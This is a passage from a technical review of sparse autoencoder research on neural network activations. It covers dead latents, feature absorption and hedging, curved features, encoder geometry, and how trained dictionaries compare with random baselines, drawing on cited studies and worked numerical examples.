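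A later method, AuxK, adds a loss that trains unused latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. Both AuxK and the earlier method treat unused latents as a problem that arises during training. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that many of these latents never fire, even at the start of training.

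If μ is the average activation and w holds a latent's encoder weights, the latent's input before the ReLU is

w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every activation, so if it is strongly negative, no activation can turn the latent on. Simon and colleagues measure this problem with γ, the length of μ divided by the overall size of the variation around it. For randomly initialised weights and 100,000 activations, they calculate that the ReLU leaves a share Φ(−4.26/γ) of the latents permanently off, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold 3, the share is 39%.

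More latents never activate under TopK, because it selects the same few every time, those that line up best with μ. With 64 of 8,192 latents active at once, the corresponding formula gives 98% that never activate, which matches the share observed on AlphaFold 3 before training.

An SAE can learn to subtract the mean through its bias, but this is slow. In artificial data with a γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still unused after two million steps. AuxK can't revive latents whose input is always negative, because its loss also passes through a ReLU.

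Setting the bias to the centre of the data before training solves most of the problem. On AlphaFold 3, this reduced the share of unused latents at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. On ESM3, another protein model, an SAE with 2,048 latents and a centred start captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred SAE four times as large captured 73.

The exception was Evo1, a genomic model in which four of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. After centring, 73% of its SAE latents were still unused at the start, and whitening reduced this to zero. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without unused latents on every language model they tested, so centring matters most for other kinds of networks.

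Classical dictionary learning often begins by subtracting the mean from the data. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues initialized their bias at the centre of the data. Later SAE work did so inconsistently, and nobody had explained when it was necessary.

### Carried over or found again?

SAE researchers took some of these choices directly from the older fields. They dropped others and later restored them, and they reached some independently while fixing practical problems.

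| Choice in the older fields | What happened in SAE research |
|---|---|
| L1 penalty with atoms of limited length | Carried over from the start |
| Keeping the k largest coefficients | Carried over through the k-sparse autoencoder |
| Hard thresholding | Found again as JumpReLU |
| Refitting after selection | Found again in gated SAEs and fine-tuning |
| Replacing unused atoms | Apparently found again as resampling |
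| Signed coefficients | Dropped, then restored in AbsTopK |
| Subtracting the mean | Used inconsistently |
| Whitening | Mostly dropped, then tested again in 2025 |
| Setting λ from the noise level | Still missing |

Researchers might be able to estimate a noise level for activations by adding random noise of increasing size to a layer until the language model's predictions start to change, then using the size just below that point as σ. A code would not need to reproduce anything smaller than σ, because the model barely responds to it. The estimate would be rough, since a network may be far more sensitive in some directions than in others, but researchers could use it to set λ without relying on reconstruction error.

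## Why do features split, merge and absorb one another?

Most of the theory so far assumes that each feature has a single direction and that features occur more or less independently. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a language model. Every Korean recipe is also Korean text, so those two features can't be independent. The days of the week form a cycle, which a single direction can't represent. On data like these, even a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a well-chosen penalty and L0 can learn latents with unexplained gaps, latents that mix features, and dozens of latents for what looks like one concept.

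### How absorption saves a latent

The earlier example of K, the direction for Korean text, and r, the extra direction for Korean recipes, showed that the L1 penalty favours a merged atom over r. To see what this does to the latent for K, let both features have strength 1 when present, again along directions of length 1 at right angles. The activation for a Korean token is then either K or K + r, and two dictionaries reconstruct both perfectly:

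| Activation | Faithful dictionary, with atoms K and r | Absorbing dictionary, with atoms K and (K + r)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| K | K latent at 1, L1 cost 1 | K latent at 1, L1 cost 1 |
| K + r | Both latents at 1, L1 cost 2 | Merged latent at √2, L1 cost about 1.41 |

A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but the merged atom also saves it one active latent, which it can spend on another feature.

The Korean latent then has to switch off on Korean recipes. An encoder row of K − r does this, since it gives 1 for K and 0 for K + r. Anyone who looked at the texts that activate this latent most strongly would see only Korean and label it "Korean", without learning from those examples that it misses Korean recipes.

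Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this fault and proved that it lowers the loss in a setting like this one. Their proof doesn't fix the length of the atoms, so the drop is even larger, from 2 to 1. They also trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature appeared only with another, it merged those two and still recovered the other two. A BatchTopK SAE did the same in a slightly larger test. The features in both tests were orthogonal, so absorption doesn't require superposition.

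The gap can be partial. A merged atom contains K and r in a fixed ratio, so it fits poorly when their relative strengths vary. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, its latent still fired alongside the child as a small correction, at around 0.2 instead of 1. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on tokens with both. A threshold set using ordinary Korean text could miss such weak activity.

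### The word "short"

Looking for absorption in a real model requires features whose hierarchy is known in advance. Chanin and colleagues used spelling, because the word "short" always starts with S. They prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word, trained a linear probe for each letter, and compared the probes with the latents of hundreds of public SAEs.

No SAE matched the probes. One SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 would mean it fired on all the right words and no others). It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The second latent's atom pointed only slightly in the S direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the probe. But this latent fired about five times as strongly as the S latent usually did, so it added a similar amount in the S direction.

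They then switched latents off one at a time. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's score for the letter S, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. After they took the S component out of the "short" atom, removing the latent made almost no difference. This is convincing evidence that the "short" latent had absorbed the feature.

The general rate of absorption is harder to measure. A case counted as absorption when the probe detected the letter, none of the letter's own latents activated, and one other latent clearly carried the information. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rate reached about 0.35 in the worst SAEs. It rose with larger dictionaries and lower L0.

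Chanin and colleagues consider their measure an underestimate because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. But they set its thresholds by hand, and nobody has estimated how often it reports absorption where there is none. It also stops working after layer 17, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token. So 0.35 is a poor guide to how often a latent for Korean, let alone one for deception, would fail to activate when it should. Evidence about remedies relies on the same task, which later designs such as *Tree SAE* (2026) also use to measure absorption.

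### Too few latents

Smaller dictionaries may absorb less, but they have a different fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, traced it to the reconstruction error instead of the sparsity penalty.

Suppose that 30% of tokens contain only K, the feature for Korean, 10% contain both K and r, the feature for recipes, and the SAE has one latent for both features. If the latent's atom is K, it misses r on every recipe, and the average squared error is 0.10. The best single atom is 0.96K + 0.29r, which lowers the error to 0.07 but makes the latent for Korean partly about recipes. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because r never occurs without K, so the mixed latent fires no more often than a clean one.

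Hedging can occur whenever features are correlated, even if they don't form a strict hierarchy. It mixes features much as setting L0 too low does, including adding negative amounts of features that tend not to occur together. But hedging can occur at any L0 if the SAE has fewer latents than there are features, which is probably true of every language-model SAE so far.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old atoms had contained pieces of missing features, they should lose those pieces once the features had their own latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the old atoms did move more along the directions of the new ones than along random directions. The effect was large in SAEs with up to about 4,096 latents and much smaller in larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536.

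In one case study, a single added latent came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The existing atom that lost most of the new latent's direction belonged to a latent for "rel", the HTML attribute used to link stylesheets.

This shows that an atom's meaning depends on how many other atoms there are, but it doesn't show which version is right. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may store correlated features partly together, in which case a mixed atom could describe the network correctly.

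### Between the grid points

In these examples the right dictionary exists, but training produces a different one. For a feature that takes a continuous range of values, there may be no right dictionary of finite size. Signal-processing researchers encountered this problem with frequencies.

Suppose a dictionary consists of pure tones that each complete a whole number of cycles over a long recording. A tone with 100 cycles needs one atom, but a tone with 100.5 cycles matches no single atom, so its energy spreads over the whole dictionary. The two nearest atoms account for 81% of the energy, and reaching 99% takes about 40 atoms. The code is therefore hardly sparse, even though the signal contains only one tone.

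The obvious remedy is a finer grid of frequencies, but neighbouring atoms then become more alike:

| Spacing between atoms | Energy the best single atom can miss | Inner product of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 59% | 0 |
| ½ cycle | 19% | 0.64 |
| 1/10 cycle | 0.8% | 0.98 |

Even with half-cycle spacing, the mutual coherence is so high that the classical guarantee of a unique code covers only a single atom.

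Yuejie Chi, Louis Scharf, Ali Pezeshki and Robert Calderbank analysed this problem, called basis mismatch, in 2011. Their bounds on the error of L1 recovery grow in proportion to both the mismatch and the size of the grid. They stressed that real sources will not fall exactly on the grid points, however fine the grid is. Later methods avoided the problem by estimating frequency as a continuous quantity, without a grid.

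An SAE has the advantage of learning its atoms, so it can place them where the data are. But if the data fill a curve, the atoms are still only sample points along it.

### Circles and counts

Such curves seem to exist in language models. Engels and colleagues found that several models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Shi and colleagues recount that, in two of the models, replacing only the part of the activation that contains the circle had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that has to break text into lines of fixed width. They found that it represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in a low-dimensional space. Each SAE latent fires for a range of counts, so the latents divide the curve into stretches.

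The L1 penalty is lower when more atoms cover a curve. For example, suppose evenly spaced atoms lie around a circle of radius 1, and each point on the circle is a non-negative sum of its nearest atoms. The largest L1 norm of the coefficients at any point is 1.41 with four atoms, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. The inner product of neighbouring atoms rises from 0 to 0.71 and then 0.97, as it does on the frequency grid.

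Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on this circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and levelled off only after dozens. They worried that an SAE might use its latents to represent common features that lie on manifolds (smooth curves or surfaces) instead of finding rare features.

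They worked out when this would happen. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature falls as 1/n^β when n latents cover it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features an SAE finds grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, and it took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found just 3 million features.

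However, nobody knows the real values of α and β, and another experiment by Michaud and colleagues suggests the problem may not always occur. When the data varied in strength as well as position, filling a ring instead of a thin circle, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs didn't tile the shape. They therefore leave open whether the problem affects real SAEs.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a curved feature. It can capture the feature with a small fixed group of atoms that spans the space containing the curve, or tile it with atoms that each respond to one stretch. They prove that capture works if the right group of atoms exists and the coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the dimension of that space. For a circle, k is 2, so the limit is 1/3, and the coherence of eight tiles is already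 higher.

On artificial data with known curves, the SAE captured the curves best when about four latents were active. With fewer, it broke the curves into unrelated pieces, and with more, many redundant latents fired at each point. SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B mostly resembled the redundant case. Shi and colleagues note that none of the five designs tested on that model captured a curve with close to the minimum number of latents.

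If an SAE tiles a curve, two runs can place their tiles differently and both be correct. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason SAEs with different random seeds disagree. In support, they found that atoms matched poorly between runs overall but better within individual curves. This might also explain why larger dictionaries agreed less in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, since finer tiles are easier to shift past one another.

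But a circle in the activations doesn't prove that the network has a two-dimensional feature. Prieto and colleagues obtained a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, one for each month, and in that case twelve latents would be correct.

### What each encoder can single out

The shape of a feature also affects how well an encoder can detect it, because an encoder's units can only fire in regions of certain shapes. Hindupur and colleagues worked out these regions for three common encoders and designed a fourth, SpaDE, to relax these limits.

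| Encoder | Where a latent can fire | What it assumes about features |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each feature from the rest |
| TopK | Within certain ranges of direction | Features differ in direction and need equally many latents |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Features are far apart |

Suppose a weak activation along direction K marks a Korean name in an English sentence, and a strong one marks Korean text. A ReLU latent can fire on both or only on the strong one, but it can't fire on the weak one alone, because a strong activation passes any threshold that a weak one in the same direction passes.

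The first test used clusters of points in a plane. ReLU and JumpReLU latents achieved an F1 of 1 on a cluster far from the centre, but never exceeded 0.5 on one close to it. SpaDE scored 1 on both. The second test used five clusters whose number of dimensions ranged from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small k suited all five. The other encoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

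SpaDE converts the distances between an activation and each learned point into nonnegative coefficients that sum to 1, so its reconstruction is a weighted average of atoms plus a constant. This suits clusters well, and on image activations some SpaDE latents identified an object class perfectly. But every experiment used features that exclude one another, such as parts of speech or image classes. A Korean recipe contains several features at once, and it isn't clear that averaging atoms would separate them. Hindupur and colleagues don't present SpaDE as the best SAE in general. Their more useful result may be that two SAEs with similar error and L0 can find different features because their encoders differ.

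### Building the structure in

Signal-processing researchers and statisticians had their own answer to dependent features, which was to change the penalty. The L1 norm counts each coefficient separately. Group sparsity instead divides the atoms into groups and adds up the lengths of the groups' coefficient lists:

R(z) = Σ ‖z_g‖, summed over the groups g

If two atoms at right angles form one group and their coefficients can be negative, a point at angle φ on the circle has the coefficients cos φ and sin φ. Its penalty is √(cos²φ + sin²φ), which is always 1. This is no higher than the L1 penalty with an unlimited number of tiles, so tiling the circle does not lower the penalty.

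The drawback is that rotating the two atoms within their plane doesn't change the penalty, so the data determine the plane but not the individual atoms. A researcher therefore has to interpret the group as a whole.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer applied such groups to photographs in 2000, in a method called independent subspace analysis. Their groups behaved like complex cells in the visual cortex, responding to an edge of a certain orientation regardless of its exact position. A topographic version from 2001 places the atoms on a grid, where each shares a group with its neighbours. That arrangement would suit the character count, where latents for similar counts fire together, but none of the common SAE designs uses it.

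Bhalla and colleagues instead look for the groups after training, by checking which latents tend to fire together and which tend not to. On artificial data, the groups they found matched the true curves. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method separated latents for colours, days and temperatures, while comparing the atoms' directions did not. It needs no retraining, but they call it unreliable when a latent contributes to several curves. The statistical model behind one version also assumes that any combination of latents can fire, which isn't true of a TopK SAE.

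Tree-structured penalties are designed for hierarchies, and Rodolphe Jenatton and colleagues applied them to dictionary learning around 2010. Each atom forms a group with all its descendants. If r sits below K in the tree, the penalty for a Korean recipe is √2 for the group of both atoms plus 1 for r alone, or 2.41. If the merged atom takes the place of r, the penalty is √2 + √2, or 2.83, so the faithful code now has the lower penalty. But this works only if the tree is right. If the dictionary has a free place at the top of the tree, the merged atom can go there with a penalty of √2, and absorption again gives the lower penalty.

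Matryoshka SAEs are the nearest common counterpart, though their nested dictionaries put latents in an order instead of a tree. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the Korean latent but not the recipe latent. If the Korean latent doesn't fire on a Korean recipe, that dictionary's squared error is 2, compared with 1 if it does. Absorption therefore increases the error, and this increase can outweigh the reduction in the sparsity penalty.

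The small dictionary is also a narrow SAE, however, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. In the encoder, hedging adds some r to the Korean latent's row and absorption subtracts some, so with the right balance the two can cancel.

They tried this on Gemma-2-2B with five nested dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents, giving each smaller dictionary a constant fraction of the weight of the next larger one. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and one concept-removal test, and it still scored well on absorption. They could not explain why larger fractions did better on a second concept-removal test, which should have measured much the same thing as the first. They also show that one setting can't always balance every pair of features.

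Shi and colleagues point out that nesting also imposes a hierarchy on the dictionary, whether or not the network has one. The matching pursuit SAE is designed for the same purpose as nesting, but it changes the encoder instead of the loss.

An ordinary dictionary needs a separate atom for the same shape at every position in an image, whereas a convolutional dictionary stores the shape once, with a map of where it occurs. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) describes an SAE built on this principle. It first selects a few shapes, treating each shape's whole map as one group, and then makes each map sparse. As a handwritten digit moved across the image, a standard SAE kept switching latents, while the convolutional SAE kept the same latents and shifted their maps.

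This removes one kind of splitting, but only for data with a known layout, such as an image, where each position has neighbours. The numbers in a language model's activation vector have no meaningful order, so an atom can't slide along them, though it could perhaps slide from token to token.

### Is splitting a fault?

Bricken and colleagues, who described feature splitting in 2023, suggested that it might be a change in resolution. A small dictionary might have one latent for Korean, and a larger one might have separate latents for Korean news, recipes and poetry. On this view, both dictionaries can be accurate, and there may be no single correct level of detail.

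Chanin and colleagues largely agree, despite their findings on absorption. One of their SAEs had two latents for words that start with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. A probe that used both did clearly better than one that used either alone. Such a split does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the feature. Larger dictionaries can also be more useful. In models trained on board games, increasing the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved the match with known board properties, although the usual quality measures barely changed.

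But an SAE can also split a feature that has no finer parts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) report this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using a toy model whose data formed two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. As Shi and colleagues describe the result, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for a wide range of penalties. The extra latents fitted the random scatter within each cloud. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that a simple yes-or-no property, which of two names comes first in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents. Most of these fired on small, separate sets of sentences with nothing obvious in common, so the split doesn't seem to add useful detail.

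According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries only add detail. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding the latents that resembled nothing in the smaller SAE cut its error by about 10%, so the smaller SAE had missed some information altogether. They then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of an SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE had only 2,304 atoms, with about four active at a time, but it explained 55% of the variance in the first SAE's atoms. In an earlier study of this kind, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

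Many latents in larger dictionaries are combinations, so these dictionaries don't simply approach a list of basic units. The absorption example would lead us to expect this, since using one merged atom incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using its parts separately. Still, Leask and colleagues analysed only the atoms, not what the network does with them. The network might well treat a combination such as Einstein as a single unit, even if one of its parts is German.

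Whether a split is real therefore depends on how later layers use the resulting latents. To test the Korean latents, a researcher could replace the news latent's activity with the poetry latent's and check whether the model's predictions change in ways that fit the two labels. If they hardly change, one latent would have been enough. Shi and colleagues found no study that had done this for the split latents in GPT-2.

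## Do learned dictionaries beat random ones?

One way to find out what training adds to a dictionary is to replace it with a random one and see what gets worse. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with random atoms also has an interpretable latent for Korean, finding one in a trained SAE is little evidence that training discovered the network's own features. Image-recognition researchers made this kind of comparison in 2011 to find out which part of sparse coding was responsible for its good results.

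### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

Coates and Ng (2011) built dictionaries of 1,600 atoms for 6-by-6-pixel colour patches in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*. They combined each dictionary with several encoders and trained a linear classifier on the codes. Their main test was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The table gives cross-validation accuracy for some combinations, each at its best settings.

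| Dictionary | Encoder: sparse coding | Encoder: soft threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Randomly chosen image patches | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned with one atom per patch, much like k-means | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| Learned with sparse coding | 78.5% | 78.5% |

On the final test images, a dictionary of random patches with a soft threshold reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for a system that used sparse coding both to learn the dictionary and to encode the images. The random-patch system only required training the classifier and choosing one threshold.

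The noise atoms contain no information about photographs, and they did clearly worse than learned atoms. The random patches are pieces of photographs, so common patterns are well represented among them. Coates and Ng concluded that a dictionary only has to tile the input space roughly, so that a few atoms lie near any patch. They expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries, whereas theirs had 1,600 atoms for inputs with only 108 dimensions.

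The encoder made a larger difference. The dictionary learned with one atom per patch scored 71.4% when the encoder also used one atom per patch, and 78.7% when the encoder used sparse coding. The soft threshold, which Denil later identified as one step of a sparse coding solver, did about as well as the full solver when there were many labelled images. With few labels, the full solver did better, scoring 59.0% against 54.9% on the STL-10 dataset.

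### What the architecture contributes

Random weights also did well in other systems, and Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) explained one reason in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They studied networks whose units apply a filter at neighbouring positions in an image, square the responses and add them up. They proved that a pattern of regular stripes at the filter's strongest frequency excites such a unit almost as much as any input can. A unit with a random filter therefore still prefers stripes of a certain width and orientation, and it largely ignores their exact position. These properties are useful for recognising objects and don't have to be learned.

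Saxe and colleagues found that training improved every architecture they tried. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy, and the best network with random weights reached 53.2%. But many trained networks did worse than random networks with a better architecture, so the team suggested that researchers also report the score with random weights, to show how much of a result comes from learning.

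In the same year, Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit seemed to find the opposite of Coates and Ng in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* Filters learned with a sparsity penalty beat random ones, but computing sparse codes at recognition time was no better than applying the filters directly. Sparse codes helped only under strong random noise, where they raised accuracy from 60.3% to 63.5%.

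*On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification* (Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues, 2014) traced much of the disagreement to overlapping patches. Coates and Ng had encoded overlapping patches, so each part of the image entered the code many times, and a threshold removed weak, redundant responses. On grey images, raising that threshold from 0 to 1 improved accuracy from 70.1% to 74.7% when patches overlapped, but reduced it from 46.9% to 40.1% when they didn't.

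Image classification researchers could save computation by using a dictionary that was easy to build, but its success is a problem for interpretability researchers, who want to interpret the dictionary itself.

### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, put the randomness in the language model and trained the SAE normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared SAEs on five versions:

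- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a copy with every weight replaced by noise of the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix
- the same kind of copy, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output)
- a control with trained weights, in which every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, so that the input carried no information about the text

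As in earlier studies, the team scored 100 latents from each SAE by how well a language model's descriptions predicted their activity. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar between the trained and random versions. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

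The SAEs on random models had found real but not very interesting features. One latent in an untrained model fired on the word "papers". Another, in a randomised copy, fired on "Stark", whether the text was about Starkville, Mississippi, or Tony Stark. A latent that responds to one token can be easy to describe, and a random network preserves the information about which token it received. Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that random networks preserve sparse structure already in the input. If the input is Dz for some sparse code z, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has a new dictionary but the same code. The other is that random networks make their activations sparser. Toy experiments by Heap and colleagues gave some support to both.

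Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones, the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. Entropy is low if the latent responds to a single token and high if its activity is spread over many. It rose from layer to layer in trained models and stayed lower in random ones. High entropy alone isn't enough to show learned structure, since the control also had it, but only the trained model had latents that were both spread over many tokens and well described. A latent that fires on many different Korean words is therefore better evidence of learned structure than one that fires on a single Korean word.

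Heap and colleagues mention work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They don't claim that SAEs miss what a trained model has learned.

### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and put the randomness in the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change. Only the encoder learns.
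- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random atoms, and training can turn them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights. Only the activation threshold and the atoms learn.

They trained all of them on 500 million tokens, mainly using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. These results are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing tests how well one latent, or a group of five, identifies a concept such as the language of a text. Editing tests whether swapping latents changes one fact about something, such as a city, without changing others.

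| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say in summary that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure.

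It is also too strong to say that random dictionaries "match" trained ones. Across two SAE designs and three layers, with three random seeds each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance. With so few seeds, the other 19 comparisons aren't good evidence of equality.

Each editing score is the average of two parts, which measure whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first part completely and pass the second. Relative to that baseline, the frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain.

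On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was exactly chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Because the editing test barely separates a working dictionary from a broken one, a good score doesn't show that a dictionary is good, and a near-tie is equally poor evidence that the trained dictionary is no better than a random one.

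The interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines train all 170 million encoder weights freely, so their latents have learned firing patterns even though their atoms are random or partly random. It therefore isn't surprising that people can interpret these latents.

In the frozen-encoder baseline, which makes the firing patterns random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90. This metric therefore distinguishes learned firing patterns from random ones. Still, 30% of 73,728 latents is about 22,000, so a researcher could easily fill a page with convincing examples from an SAE with a random encoder.

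### How random is a soft-frozen atom?

The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive baseline, so it matters a lot whether its atoms are still random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that they nearly are. They calculate that the chance of even one of the 73,728 starting atoms reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with any given feature direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the soft-frozen SAE must do well by combining nearly fixed, random directions instead of learning features.

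The calculation rules out atoms that point almost exactly along a feature. It doesn't rule out atoms that have learned a great deal about it. Let s be an atom's starting direction and f a learned direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The atom

0.8s + 0.6f

has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, but its cosine similarity with f is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with f, and the best of 73,728 random directions reaches only about 0.1. If f is the direction for Korean, this atom points towards Korean far more strongly than any random atom would.

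The random part also matters less when several such atoms work together, because the different starting directions mostly don't add up. If n atoms share the same f and fire together, the best reconstruction of f leaves a squared error of

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36n)

That is 64% with one atom, 26% with five and 15% with ten. An SAE with 160 active latents has room for such groups.

Whether soft-frozen SAEs form these groups is unknown, but the scores suggest that the learned part of the atoms is important. When frozen and soft-frozen SAEs both started from uniformly random atoms, letting the soft-frozen atoms turn by up to 37 degrees raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.79 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.73. With a stricter limit of about 18 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.95), which allows a learned component of at most 0.31, the scores were 0.69 and 0.68. The soft-frozen decoder is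 therefore better described as a constrained trained dictionary than as a random one.

In probing, by contrast, frozen atoms scored 0.67 and soft-frozen ones 0.66, so what the atoms learned made no visible difference. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and these scores support their criticism of the metric.

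The frozen decoder in the table isn't purely random either. Its atoms come from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which makes them a little more like Coates and Ng's image patches than like their noise. Matching the covariance raised the decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data is stronger evidence about dictionaries because the true atoms are known. They generated signals from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match.

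| | All features equally frequent | Frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% recovered | 43% recovered |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none recovered | 7% to 9% recovered |

When feature frequencies varied, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance even though they recovered only 9% of the true features. They mainly found the most common features, and with the frequencies used here, the most common 9% account for nearly 60% of all activity. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance without learning anything about rare features, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to find a rare but dangerous feature in a language model.

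When frequencies were equal, the three failing designs still explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of BatchTopK's 3,200 target features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8.

TopK's success shows that the right dictionary was learnable from such data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its hard limit on the number of active features for every input leaves fewer alternatives in training. That may be right, but it is a little odd, because the true number of active features varied between signals and BatchTopK can adapt to that. TopK again came closest to the true atoms on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features.

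They argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. Correlated features probably would, but their test may already be harder than the real case in another way, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs on Gemma had one active latent for every 14. Donoho and Tanner's threshold implies that L1 minimisation with the true dictionary could recover most codes only up to roughly 15 active features, so even a good solver would often fail with the 20 in their test.

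They also trained frozen versions of TopK on Gemma, and these scored close to the fully trained TopK SAE. They conclude from this that TopK's advantage on artificial data doesn't carry over to language models. But that conclusion relies on the same metrics they had just found inadequate. If the metrics don't distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones, a trained TopK SAE could have found many true features on Gemma without scoring much higher than its frozen versions.

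### Better comparisons

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs themselves, and the evidence supports this more modest reading. Two other 2026 papers make their own comparisons.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports that learned latents clearly helped in matching corresponding terms from different sources, such as biomedical vocabularies. On the biomedical tasks, a trained SAE beat a random encoder of the same width by 0.10 to 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the right match always comes first. The random codes also did worse than the raw activations. The two encoders had nearly the same number of active latents on average. But the random one used its latents less evenly, and 11% of them never fired in a calibration sample, which may account for some of the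 gap.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 SAEs trained on artificial data with SAEs that have random weights or shuffled atoms and, as an upper limit, with an "oracle" that has the true atoms and returns the true codes. The upper limit makes it easier to judge the gap between a trained and a random SAE. A gap of 0.03 is a tenth of the possible improvement if the oracle is 0.3 ahead of the random SAE, but three quarters of it if the oracle is only 0.04 ahead.

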